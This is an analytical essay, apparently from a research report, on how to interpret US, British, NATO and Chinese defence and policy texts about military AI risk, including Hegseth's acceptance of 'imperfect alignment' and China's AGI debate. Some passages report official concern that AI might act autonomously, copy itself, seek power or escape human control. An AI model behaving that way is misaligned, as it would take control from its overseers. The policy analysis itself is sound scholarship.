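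The most quoted passage in the memorandum comes under the heading "Speed Wins". Hegseth calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and tells the department to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". He then writes, "We must accept that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks ..." In the next sentence he orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly its main projects deploy their systems.

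AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he told his commanders to field systems that might not reliably do so. But he doesn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he twice uses it in the bureaucratic sense, for policies that agree with each other. He could have meant that the department shouldn't wait until every office and plan agrees. The surrounding sentences are about organisational pace, which somewhat favours this reading. But "risks of imperfect alignment" would be an odd way to describe offices and plans that don't yet agree, and by 2026 anyone drafting a text on AI would probably have known the technical sense.

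Even if the technical reading is right, the sentence is still a comparison. An official could agree with it while thinking misaligned systems almost harmless, or while thinking them very dangerous but defeat by a rival worse. It is therefore poor evidence of how large Hegseth believed the danger to be, but much better evidence of what he wanted the department to do, because instructions follow from it. In the public text he orders measurements of deployment speed, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but not of accidents or failures. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, which quotes the passage, concludes that delay now counts as a strategic risk, which seems fair under either reading.

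### Two White House memoranda

Presidents also issue directives on AI to the defence department and the intelligence agencies together. Biden's was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It tells agency heads to monitor nine kinds of risk from their own use of AI:

- physical harm
- loss of privacy
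- discrimination
- use by operators who don't understand the system
- lack of transparency
- lack of accountability
- leaks of secret training data
- poor performance
- deliberate manipulation by adversaries

An earlier section covers loss of control, which is not on the list. In it, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests had to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models able to do so. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks and the National Security Agency for cyberattacks. Biden also asked for "responsible speed" and warned that the country would otherwise lose ground to its competitors.

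Trump cancelled NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum drops the list of nine risks and Biden's definition of "AI safety", and adds definitions of reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Trump told agencies to prioritise research on all four.

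He also added the risk that a supplier might switch off or alter a system soldiers depend on, which the Pentagon strategies had barely mentioned. Agencies must prevent this through contracts or other means. The demand for "controllable" AI is thus partly about keeping control away from companies, not only about fear of machines that escape their operators.

A reader who compares only the two memoranda could miss some of the largest changes. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* points out that nearly all the Biden policy's restrictions were in a companion framework, which banned a few uses of AI, including in the nuclear firing chain, and put conditions on a longer list of "high-impact" uses. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably included the framework.

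Readers disagreed about whether the new memorandum was cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) took much the same view. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) considered it alongside another June order and saw a more cautious approach. The disagreement is mostly about the baseline. Small Wars Journal compared the memorandum with Biden's, while Klare compared it with the free hand that the Trump administration had at first given AI companies. Both comparisons are legitimate, so researchers who report that a government has become "more cautious" need to say which earlier period they are comparing it with.

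The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 covers the whole of defence. Its public text is largely about defending the homeland, deterring China and getting allies to pay more, and it mentions AI only in passing. That brief treatment is very weak evidence of how the department views AI, because Hegseth had issued a separate AI strategy two weeks earlier.

### A changed judgement or a changed administration

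The election of 2024 may explain some of the difference between 2023 and 2026, because a new president's appointees often rewrite their predecessors' texts whether or not anyone has learned anything new about the risks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gave political reasons for replacing NSM-25, which it said contained "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. The text of NSM-25 gives little support to the second charge, since Biden had asked officials to simplify purchasing so that less experienced companies could compete. The charge may be a fairer description of what agencies actually bought, but its poor match with the text is a reason to check a successor's account of an old policy against the policy itself.

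The election can't explain everything, however. Trump was also president when the Pentagon published the 2018 summary, the most explicit of the three about ethics and safety. Hicks's strategy, written under Biden, already described rapid deployment as itself a way to manage risk, and removing policy barriers was one of its goals. Hegseth later went much further, particularly on testing.

Changes within one administration are usually better evidence of a changed judgement than changes between administrations, because fewer of the people are different. In January 2026, a Trump administration memorandum accepted "imperfect alignment", and in June another text from the administration gave priority to research on steerable and controllable systems. Officials may have become more worried in those five months. But the memorandum came from the Pentagon and the June text from the White House, so the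 comparison does not keep the issuing body fixed. An amendment by Hegseth to his own memorandum would be stronger evidence.

Governments revise some defence documents because they have reached a time limit. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and the department gave the time limit on directives as one of its reasons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new text was "not a major policy change" and was meant to clarify the old one, so the 2023 date was not a sign of new alarm about AI.

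The next revision instead began with NSPM-11, in which Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later, warning that a hurried update could compress testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force. His letter is evidence of what a critic feared, not of what the drafters intended, but it gives researchers two specific changes to look for when comparing the versions.

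To tell the two explanations apart, a reader can check whether the change began before the handover, whether something happened in between that would have given any official a reason to reconsider, and whether the new drafters answer the old argument or just delete it.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in June 2022. The ministry aimed to make the armed forces "AI ready", adopt the technology quickly and widely, strengthen the industry that supplies it, and influence how other countries develop it. A companion policy statement, published the same day, contained the ethical principles and ruled out weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. Because the strategy stressed speed and the policy statement stressed caution, a comparison that used only one of them would misjudge the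 ministry.

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 put more weight on speed and called a shift towards AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the conventional forces. It isn't really a successor to the 2022 strategy, because three outside reviewers led it, under a Labour government that had taken office the year before, and they had to cover everything from submarines to housing. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations, so these became policy, but the rest of the review doesn't necessarily represent the ministry's views. The war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do, so a Conservative government might well have moved in the same direction.

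No single election could have produced the differences between NATO's AI strategies of October 2021 and July 2024, because the alliance adopts such texts by consensus. In 2024 its members kept the six principles of responsible use from 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and "governability", the ability to detect and stop unintended behaviour. They added generative AI, which produces text and images, and gave more attention to adversaries' use of AI for disinformation. ChatGPT had come out between the two strategies, so the changes look like a response to events, although consensus also means that the text contains only the concerns that no member objected to.

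### What a risk register adds

In Britain's National Risk Register, officials can't just call every danger serious, as they could in prose, because they have to estimate each one's likelihood and impact. The register is the public version of a secret assessment. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a bad but plausible form of the event. Officials estimate the chance of this scenario occurring within five years, or within two years for a deliberate attack. For attacks, they consider what hostile groups intend, what they can do, and how vulnerable the target is. They also estimate the harm to people, the economy, essential services and several other things, and combine these estimates into one impact score.

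| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact | Deaths at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 |

In the 2025 register, a pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. These scores mean that officials think a catastrophic pandemic has at least a one in twenty chance of occurring within five years, and they let readers compare it with every other risk in the register. No defence strategy on AI contains anything like this. Hegseth compares delay with imperfect alignment without giving numbers for either, so nobody can say how much worse alignment would have to get before he changed his mind.

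The bands are so wide that officials could raise their estimate of an event's likelihood from 6% to 24% without changing its score. A score also applies only to the chosen scenario, not to the whole subject, so if officials pick a mild scenario, the number will look reassuring. Requiring the scenario to be "reasonable" may also exclude the outcomes that people who fear loss of control have in mind.

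AI has no score in the 2025 register. In 2023 officials classed it as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually weakens a country, and gave an increase in harmful disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples of its possible effects. In July 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 such risks, including AI, without scoring their likelihood or impact. Officials may not have known how to estimate the danger from AI, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes, so the missing score does not show that they think it is small.

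Officials who classed AI as a chronic risk seem to have pictured it mainly as a slow pressure that makes other problems worse. A disaster in which AI systems escaped their operators' control would be sudden, and would belong in the register next to pandemics and attacks on the power grid. If a later edition gave an AI accident its own scenario and score, that would be stronger evidence of a changed judgement than another paragraph of concern in a strategy, because someone would have had to defend the score to colleagues.

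### Secret annexes

Most of the American texts above are only partly public. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), a deputy secretary approved the full 2018 strategy in June of that year, and the department released its summary the following February. The delay gave the department time to choose what to make public. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* suggested that the department was answering two groups of critics, those who found it careless about AI in weapons and those who found it slow. The summary may give safety more prominence than the full strategy does, but outsiders cannot check this.

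NSM-25, Hegseth's memorandum and NSPM-11 all provide for classified annexes. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* explains that the public strategy, too, is only the unclassified summary of a classified text that the law requires the secretary to give Congress. This secrecy probably skews the public record. The annex to Biden's NSM-25 dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI, among other things, so the published part may make privacy and discrimination look like a larger share of official worry than they were.

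Secrecy also makes it harder to interpret the dropping of a risk from published strategies. Suppose a ministry names a risk in one strategy and omits it from the next. If there is no secret annex, a reader might put the probability of the omission at 0.8 if officials had stopped worrying and 0.1 if they hadn't, a ratio of 8. A reader who began with even odds would then be 89% confident that officials had stopped worrying. If officials who still worried might have moved the risk to a secret annex, the second probability might rise to 0.4. The ratio would then fall to 2, and the reader's confidence to 67%.

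### Shared templates

Governments borrow from each other and from published guides. UNIDIR's draft guidelines for national strategies on military AI cover twelve groups of topics, including data, suppliers, legal compliance, ethics and emergency response. Officials who worked through the list would write a paragraph on explainability and another on racial bias whether or not anyone in their ministry was worried about either. Afina based the guidelines partly on states' existing practice, after discussions with governments, so they also borrow from governments. If ten countries publish strategies with the same five risks, the ten strategies may amount to only one independent piece of evidence.

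Governments also reuse their own phrases. The American directive of 2012 required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2018 summary repeated this, and Biden's staff used part of it in NSM-25. By then it was the safe thing to write, so its presence is weak evidence of what any particular drafter thought. The Pentagon's five ethical principles, listed in the 2023 strategy, also overlap heavily with NATO's six.

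The parts of a document that don't come from a template are usually more informative. A government would have had to decide to set a deadline, name an office, create a Barrier Removal Board or leave out an item that every ally included.

### Pages that disappear

In November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had just become the Super Intelligence Office under Trump's renaming order, redesigned its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the new leadership page listed only the head of the office and the principal deputy. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. One former Pentagon official said reorganising was normal but objected to removing the information.

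The removal weakens one of the comparisons above, because Hegseth's memorandum gave this office most of the work, including the measures of speed and objectivity, and outsiders can no longer see from its website who is responsible for any of it. Since new teams often rebuild websites badly, the removal is hardly evidence of what the department believes about AI risk.

Journalists sometimes fill such gaps. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a one-page order of 30 November sent to the department's own leaders. The order contains dates that anyone can check, such as 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander of a new headquarters for drones and robots. Leaked texts are often more candid than published ones, but someone chose to release them, so the leaker's motive matters as much as the drafter's.

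Researchers can often recover older versions. The government's archive of presidential documents still holds NSM-25, although Trump has cancelled it. AGORA keeps a plain-text copy of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. A researcher who compares this copy with an official version could therefore mistake an omission for a change of policy. Researchers are safer saving the original file, with the date, on the day they first cite it.

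## Chinese party, state and military writings

The authority of Chinese writing on military AI is much harder to judge than that of Hegseth's memorandum, where it is clear who signed it and whom it binds. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noted that Chinese strategists and defence academics had published thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles, but that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had issued no official guidance on how it means to fight with AI. Foreign researchers therefore depend heavily on texts that express only their writers' own views.

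### Ranking texts by authority

The usual method for weighing these writings comes from analysts who watched for signs of war. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, writing in the US National Defense University's series China Strategic Perspectives, ranked the statements Beijing makes in disputes with other countries. Among leaders' statements, those by the Communist Party's general secretary and the premier rank highest, followed by those of Politburo members, ministers and provincial chiefs. In the Party newspaper, People's Daily, editorials rank above "commentator articles". Both represent the views of the paper and so of the Party's Central Committee, but articles signed by individuals do not.

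Godwin and Miller applied this ranking to China's attack on Vietnam in 1979. Provincial officials protested about border incidents in July 1978, and the foreign ministry had taken over by late October. On 25 December, China used a People's Daily editorial to tell Hanoi not to complain later that it had been given no clear warning, and Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February. But on four occasions between 1991 and 2004, Beijing also issued warnings of increasing rank over Taiwan without going to war. The rank of a statement is therefore better evidence of how seriously leaders take a matter than of what they will do, and no comparable record of warnings and outcomes exists for AI.

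Applied to AI, the order looks roughly like this:

| Text | Whose position it is | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decisions, speeches by the general secretary | The Party leadership | Priorities, usually without details |
| State Council plans | The central government | Tasks and targets for ministries and provinces |
| Ministry rules | One ministry | What companies and officials in its field must do |
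| Army textbooks with an editorial committee | The academy that teaches from them | What senior officers are supposed to know |
| Editorials and commentator articles in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper | The newspaper as an institution | What the army's political officers want soldiers to hear |
| Signed articles in PLA Daily | The author | An opinion that the editors found acceptable |
| Journal articles by officers and engineers | The author | What specialists are arguing about |

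The most authoritative texts are often the least specific. In The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, cited Xi Jinping's goal of "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. The phrase could mean a military with the best equipment, one able to beat the United States in a regional war, or one that operates all over the world, and Wuthnow doubted that senior officials had settled on a meaning. An engineer's article on underwater drones is far more precise, but it isn't binding on anyone. Much of the disagreement about Chinese views of AI arises because some researchers rely on authoritative but vague texts and others on specific texts with little authority.

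Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief, compares the 2017 and 2020 versions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, which China's National Defense University uses to teach senior officers. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and a team under a lieutenant general made the chapters consistent. Wuthnow calls the book teaching material rather than doctrine, though he thinks its drafters had probably seen China's secret military guidelines. The 2020 drafters wrote that they had revised it partly because warfare was moving from information technology towards AI, and they added requirements for "intelligentized" equipment to most of the chapters on the separate services. None of the additions Wuthnow lists is about AI going wrong.

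### The column and the author's post

Articles in PLA Daily vary widely in authority. The newspaper prints editorials and commentator articles, which Godwin and Miller placed a step or more below those of People's Daily. It also runs columns in which officers and academics discuss the future of war under their own names. One of them, "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", had reached more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Editors check such pieces for conformity with Party and military positions, so publication shows that an opinion was permissible but does not establish that the PLA holds it.

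An author's post seldom gives a signed article any authority, but it affects how much the author is likely to know. A professor who trains theatre commanders is much more likely than a cadet to have heard what those commanders worry about. Researchers sometimes quote both without distinguishing between them. RAND's 2026 review of Chinese military writing draws on both a major general in Henan and a cadet at the Naval Submarine Academy, who told state television that future war would be fast and intense.

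High rank can also be a reason for caution. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, warned that many of the officers who take part in public debate are specialists in political warfare and propaganda, who may write to deter foreigners or to shape opinion about the army. He added that PLA authors often fail to distinguish the forces they have from those they want. He also passed on a rule of thumb from CNA, an American research organisation, that authoritative books usually have chief editors and an editorial committee, and that their drafters have cleared the text with the relevant departments. A book with one named author is more likely to contain that author's opinions.

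### What translation changes

Official English translations of Chinese documents often give foreign readers a different meaning from the original. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry describes her 2022 comparison of passages from 91 Chinese speeches and foreign policy documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with the government's own translations. She classified the differences as minor (leaving the meaning unchanged), of degree, or of substance. Almost half of the documents had at least one difference of degree or substance.

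The changes followed a pattern. Mokry judged that 91% of the substantive differences altered the intentions China signalled, and in 70% of them the Chinese version contained more ambitions that conflict with existing international rules. In the Chinese report to the 2017 Party congress, the government intends to *accelerate the transformation* of global governance, while in the official English it has *encouraged the evolution* of global governance. Reports to Party congresses, the most authoritative texts in the system, all contained differences, but most of the leaders' domestic speeches contained none. *'Translators and traitors'*, a guide from the University of Technology Sydney, adds that foreign ministry translators often work from edited paraphrases of what a leader said.

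Foreign experts can make the opposite mistake and translate Chinese terms too aggressively. Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* reported on a RAND study of well-known American and other China specialists, all of whom read Chinese. Rush Doshi, later an official in the Biden White House, had translated *xianshouqi*, a term from board games, as "offensive moves". RAND's analysts thought "taking the initiative" was closer. Official translators tend to make Chinese aims sound milder and some Western ones make them sound more aggressive, so a reader who compares only the two English versions may find neither accurate.

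Mokry found that ordinary machine translation caught every difference of degree and nearly all of the substantive ones. It is therefore an easy and sensible way to check for omissions and softened verbs, but it doesn't help when a Chinese term has two meanings, because the software gives only one and doesn't flag the other. Two such terms are common in the debate on AI. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean AGI or merely AI with many uses.

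### What officers and engineers write

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) introduced many English-speaking readers to "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese military's term for warfare shaped by AI, the stage after "mechanized" and "informatized" warfare. Some of the Chinese military thinkers Kania read expected a singularity, the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, whom Bresnick quotes, saw AI as a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) later examined intelligentized warfare for CNA, also through articles by Chinese writers.

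Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to make such reading more systematic. In the first of its two studies, CSET said it turned to officers, engineers and academics because high-level plans are poor guides to what developers actually do, and critics can dismiss them as mere talk. Bresnick's study followed. Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) used the army newspaper instead. The most recent review is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues.

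| Study | Sample | What the Chinese authors feared |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | Miscalculation, escalation, a weaker ability to retaliate |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 2020–2022, of which 59 in detail | Untrustworthy systems, escalation, attacks on civilians and friendly troops |
| Takagi | More than 370 PLA Daily articles | Malfunction, biased data, ethical dilemmas, enemy manipulation |
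| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025, from 16 army-linked journals and the press | Scarce data, poorly trained users, hacking, errors by AI |

Writers throughout this literature fear falling behind. The experts in CSET's first sample tended to credit the American military with more AI than public reporting supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. CSET compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", and Garrison Lovely saw the same parallel in American claims about Chinese AGI. The writers Bresnick studied also believed the United States was ahead, at a time when many Americans were saying the reverse.

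Some of this pessimism may be an attempt to get funding. One of Bresnick's sources, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance, wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones and that the state should fund companies working on better materials for them. His industry stood to gain from that advice, just as the American technology executives stood to gain from advising the purchase of cloud computing. Bresnick also treated recommendations as admissions of weakness, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. This is a reasonable way to read people who can't speak freely, but some of the recommendations will be ordinary research proposals.

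Chinese writers discuss malfunction in detail. Those whose work RAND reviewed wrote that the PLA lacks realistic data for training AI, particularly underwater and in air combat. They worried about "hallucinations", in which a model invents things, and about mistakes so unlike human ones that operators would miss them. They also feared "information cocoons", in which commanders see only the options the software offers. They expected enemies to plant backdoors, feed false signals to Chinese systems, and attack the computing centres and power stations that AI depends on.

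Some authors in CSET's first sample and in Bresnick's feared that AI could start or widen a war, but Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, of AI acting outside human control, or of the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They suggested that PLA researchers might lack interest in these dangers, underestimate them, discuss them only in restricted journals, or leave them to civilians.

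The RAND researchers' choice of journals may explain much of it. The 16 include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Computer Engineering and Science*. A paper on forecasting when container trucks will reach a port would be unlikely to mention loss of control whatever its authors thought about it, so the omission is almost no evidence of their views. Bresnick searched a national database by keyword, and the articles he found included essays on strategic stability and military ethics. For some articles, the RAND researchers could read only the abstract, and authors tend to leave their misgivings out of abstracts. Their own report quotes Shi Haiming, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, warning that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action abroad by a "hegemonic" country. He was evidently thinking of escalation,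 though he blamed it on the United States.

Another problem is that officials may not share the views in these writings. Wang and colleagues wrote that "many PLA decisionmakers" were starting to recognise the difficulties of adopting AI, but most of their evidence for this comes from researchers and newspaper contributors. Bresnick was more careful and did not claim that any of his 59 main articles influenced the PLA's decisions. Of those articles, 20 had authors in the PLA or its academies, 16 came from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities.

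These studies are good evidence that Chinese specialists see many of the same technical problems as American specialists and can write about them in public. They are much weaker evidence of what commanders would do. Purchase notices, which show what units buy, are a better guide.

### Do the documents show a state drive for AGI?

The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 cited no Chinese text showing that China was racing to build AGI. Others have since looked for such a text, and the dispute over whether one exists depends mostly on the term 通用人工智能. It is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but it is also a natural label for a model that can write, translate and analyse images, as opposed to one that only recognises faces.

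*China's Advanced AI Research* (CSET, 2022), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues, made an early case that China was pursuing AGI. It argued that China's national strategy included "general AI" able to act on its own in new situations, and identified about 30 institutions working on some aspect of it, including brain-inspired AI. The evidence was mainly about research, which can show that scientists have an ambition and that somebody funds them, but not how much the leadership cares.

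In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Johnson (2025) argued that AGI had moved from a distant research goal in 2017 to an explicit aim of the Party by 2025. In his account, the Party's strategy combines spreading AI through the economy with advancing the frontier, because adoption brings it growth and legitimacy and breakthroughs would give it a form of AI that foreigners could not cut off. As evidence, he cited state-backed institutes, provincial competitions and subsidies, and Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

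Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had argued the opposite in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in June 2025. He found little evidence of an AGI programme directed from the top, noted that the Chinese term is ambiguous, and thought the story of a race served Western companies' interests. He acknowledged that he had no insight into China's defence sector. Chan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Does China care about AGI?* the following February, consistent with his testimony to Congress.

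Both sides rely on several of the same documents, so it helps to put these in order of authority and look at the wording.

| Text | Rank | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches to the Politburo, October 2018 and April 2025 | Highest | Breakthroughs at the "frontier"; no mention of AGI |
| Account of a Politburo meeting, 2023 | Highest | Uses 通用人工智能 |
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | State Council | One passing mention, in a phrase about mathematical models and theory |
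| "AI+" plan, August 2025 | State Council | No direct mention; foundation models, AI agents and adoption |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | Ministry | "General large models" (通用大模型), a different term |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | Local | "Exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能 |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Local | Five research fields under the heading of 通用人工智能 |

Most of the explicit mentions of AGI are in local documents. Chinese cities compete for companies and central funds, which gives local officials a reason to use the most ambitious term available. Johnson often read AGI into national texts that don't mention it. He wrote that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" although Xi never used the term, and he described the AI+ plan as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. Talk of frontiers and breakthroughs is common in Chinese science policy. The leadership would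 probably use such language whether it wanted AGI or only better industrial software, so it is weak evidence for either aim.

The exception is the Politburo meeting of 2023, which is the best single item for Johnson's case because the Party's top leaders approved the wording. Oddly, he doesn't cite it. Chan does, and answers it with a later People's Daily article that contrasts general AI with AI built for a single task. But the passage he quotes supports his reading less than he suggests. It describes general AI as "also known as strong AI" and able to reason from one case to another as people do, which is fairly close to what Americans mean by AGI. Even if the article were clearer, it would not settle the matter, because it did not represent the Central Committee's views unless it ran as an editorial or a commentator article.

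Chan's second argument is that Chinese executives talk about AGI while officials are silent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in Chinese that "our destination is AGI", using the English letters, which removes the ambiguity. The heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have made similar statements. Johnson took such statements as signs of the Party-state's thinking, reasoning that companies carry out its plans. Chan added that a government hiding an AGI programme would probably stop executives from advertising the goal. That is a fair point about total secrecy, but officials could let companies talk and still conceal a military project.

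He also set out three things that a government racing to AGI would be expected to do:

- It would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible. Beijing instead limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers.
- It would gather the country's computing power under central control. The national computing network is a slow project to connect scattered data centres, and Alibaba and Tencent still run their own.
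- It would keep its best models secret. Officials have encouraged companies to publish them.

These are better evidence than vocabulary because each choice means giving something up, but they are not decisive. A leadership that expects AGI in 15 years, and a US chip cutoff before then, might well sacrifice some speed now to build its own supply. Johnson's emphasis on self-reliance would lead us to expect this. The three tests are therefore strong evidence against a crash programme but much weaker evidence against a patient one.

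The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Johnson himself wrote that the pursuit of AGI was no "quixotic moonshot", and Chan listed several state-backed institutes that work on it openly. The documents support the claim that parts of the Chinese state pay for research aimed at AGI, but not that the leadership has organised the country around reaching AGI first. They indicate that national policy is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices.

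### AGI in the army newspaper

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. The article is relevant to the defence sector, which Ó hÉigeartaigh could not observe. It also largely avoids the translation problem, because it spells out the Chinese term once and then uses "AGI" in English letters.

Rong and Hu reject the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. They argue that it could reduce miscalculation between enemies, but could also make commanders overconfident and, by favouring the attacker, make striking first look like the best defence. They expect countries that are behind to field immature systems. They ask whether people could control an AGI that surpassed them, and cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he knew of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something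 more intelligent. They want AI to remain under human supervision and to be "aligned" with human values. In their conclusion they also urge readers to study AGI so as not to fall behind, and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it. They don't say whether they consider losing control or falling behind the worse risk.

Both work at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and is well known in the army as the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Given his post, he probably understood the argument he was repeating, and some of his students have quite likely heard it too. The same words from a graduate student in a provincial journal would have shown only that the idea had reached one Chinese reader.

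Despite his rank, the article is not a statement of policy. It is a signed piece on page 7, in the "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" column, and by Godwin and Miller's standards even a PLA Daily editorial would not have represented the Party leadership's views. Much of it consists of questions. Many of its sources are foreign, including Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated crises. Rong and Hu attribute that experiment to Cornell University, probably because Cornell runs the online archive where the paper appeared, but the researchers worked elsewhere. The reliance on foreign sources suggests that the two officers were introducing a Western debate to Chinese soldiers as much as reporting a Chinese one.

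The article did not start a visible discussion. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 was mostly about practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models and connecting sensors with command systems. The article falls within the period of the RAND review, but one exception is consistent with the finding that the subject received little attention.

One article is enough to show that someone in the PLA thinks about loss of control and that its newspaper will print such thoughts, but not how many officers share the worry. An editorial on the subject, a new chapter in the next *Science of Military Strategy*, or an order about testing would each be stronger evidence that the worry is widespread than several more essays by professors.

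### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Texts of much higher rank also mention the dangers of AI, but far more briefly. In July 2024 the Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform that called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Official translators rendered *anquan* as "safety", but "security" would have been just as correct. The phrase appears in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines, biological hazards and computer networks, which suggests that the drafters saw AI as one of several hazards for regulators to manage. Its placement does not indicate which AI hazard they had in mind.

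Xi was a little more specific at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. He spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He also wanted China's AI hardware and software to be "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控), which in Chinese policy means not dependent on foreign suppliers. Counting uses of the word "controllable" would therefore mix two different fears, much as it would in Trump's memorandum of June 2026.

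In October 2025 the Central Committee issued its recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, which set the terms for the plan that the National People's Congress approved in March 2026. The committee asked for better laws, rules and ethical standards for AI, and listed AI with data, nuclear matters, space and the deep sea as fields where the state should strengthen its national security capabilities. It also called for the use of AI throughout the economy. AI safety had therefore remained in the Party's most authoritative texts for more than a year, which is some evidence of a settled concern, although the wording had become broader and no clearer.

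Chinese officials have explicitly described loss of control in lower-ranking documents. In September 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework in which it said it could not rule out that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The internet regulator released a second version a year later, which Wang and colleagues cite as a sign that civilian experts discuss dangers the military journals mostly ignore. Neither version is binding, and a Central Committee decision that mentioned AI seizing power would be much more significant. The people who draft such decisions have so far preferred a word that could refer to escaped machines, hacked networks or forbidden political content.

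Since the wording fits several beliefs, later actions are a better way to tell them apart. The two readings of China's aims predict different things:

| | If leaders are driving for AGI | If leaders mainly want AI in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Computing power and model capability | The share of firms and public bodies that use AI |
| Best models | Increasingly closed, with privileged access for the state | Open, as long as this helps adoption |
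| Safety rules | Aimed at the few companies with the strongest models | Aimed at uses, such as medicine, vehicles and online content |
| Meaning of "controllable" | The Party commands the most capable systems | Products work as intended and cause no unrest |

Johnson made some of these predictions himself. He expected more prescriptive targets for computing and capability, as well as new national programmes. So far the most prominent numerical targets are for adoption. The AI+ plan aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and similar tools by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for human-level AI.

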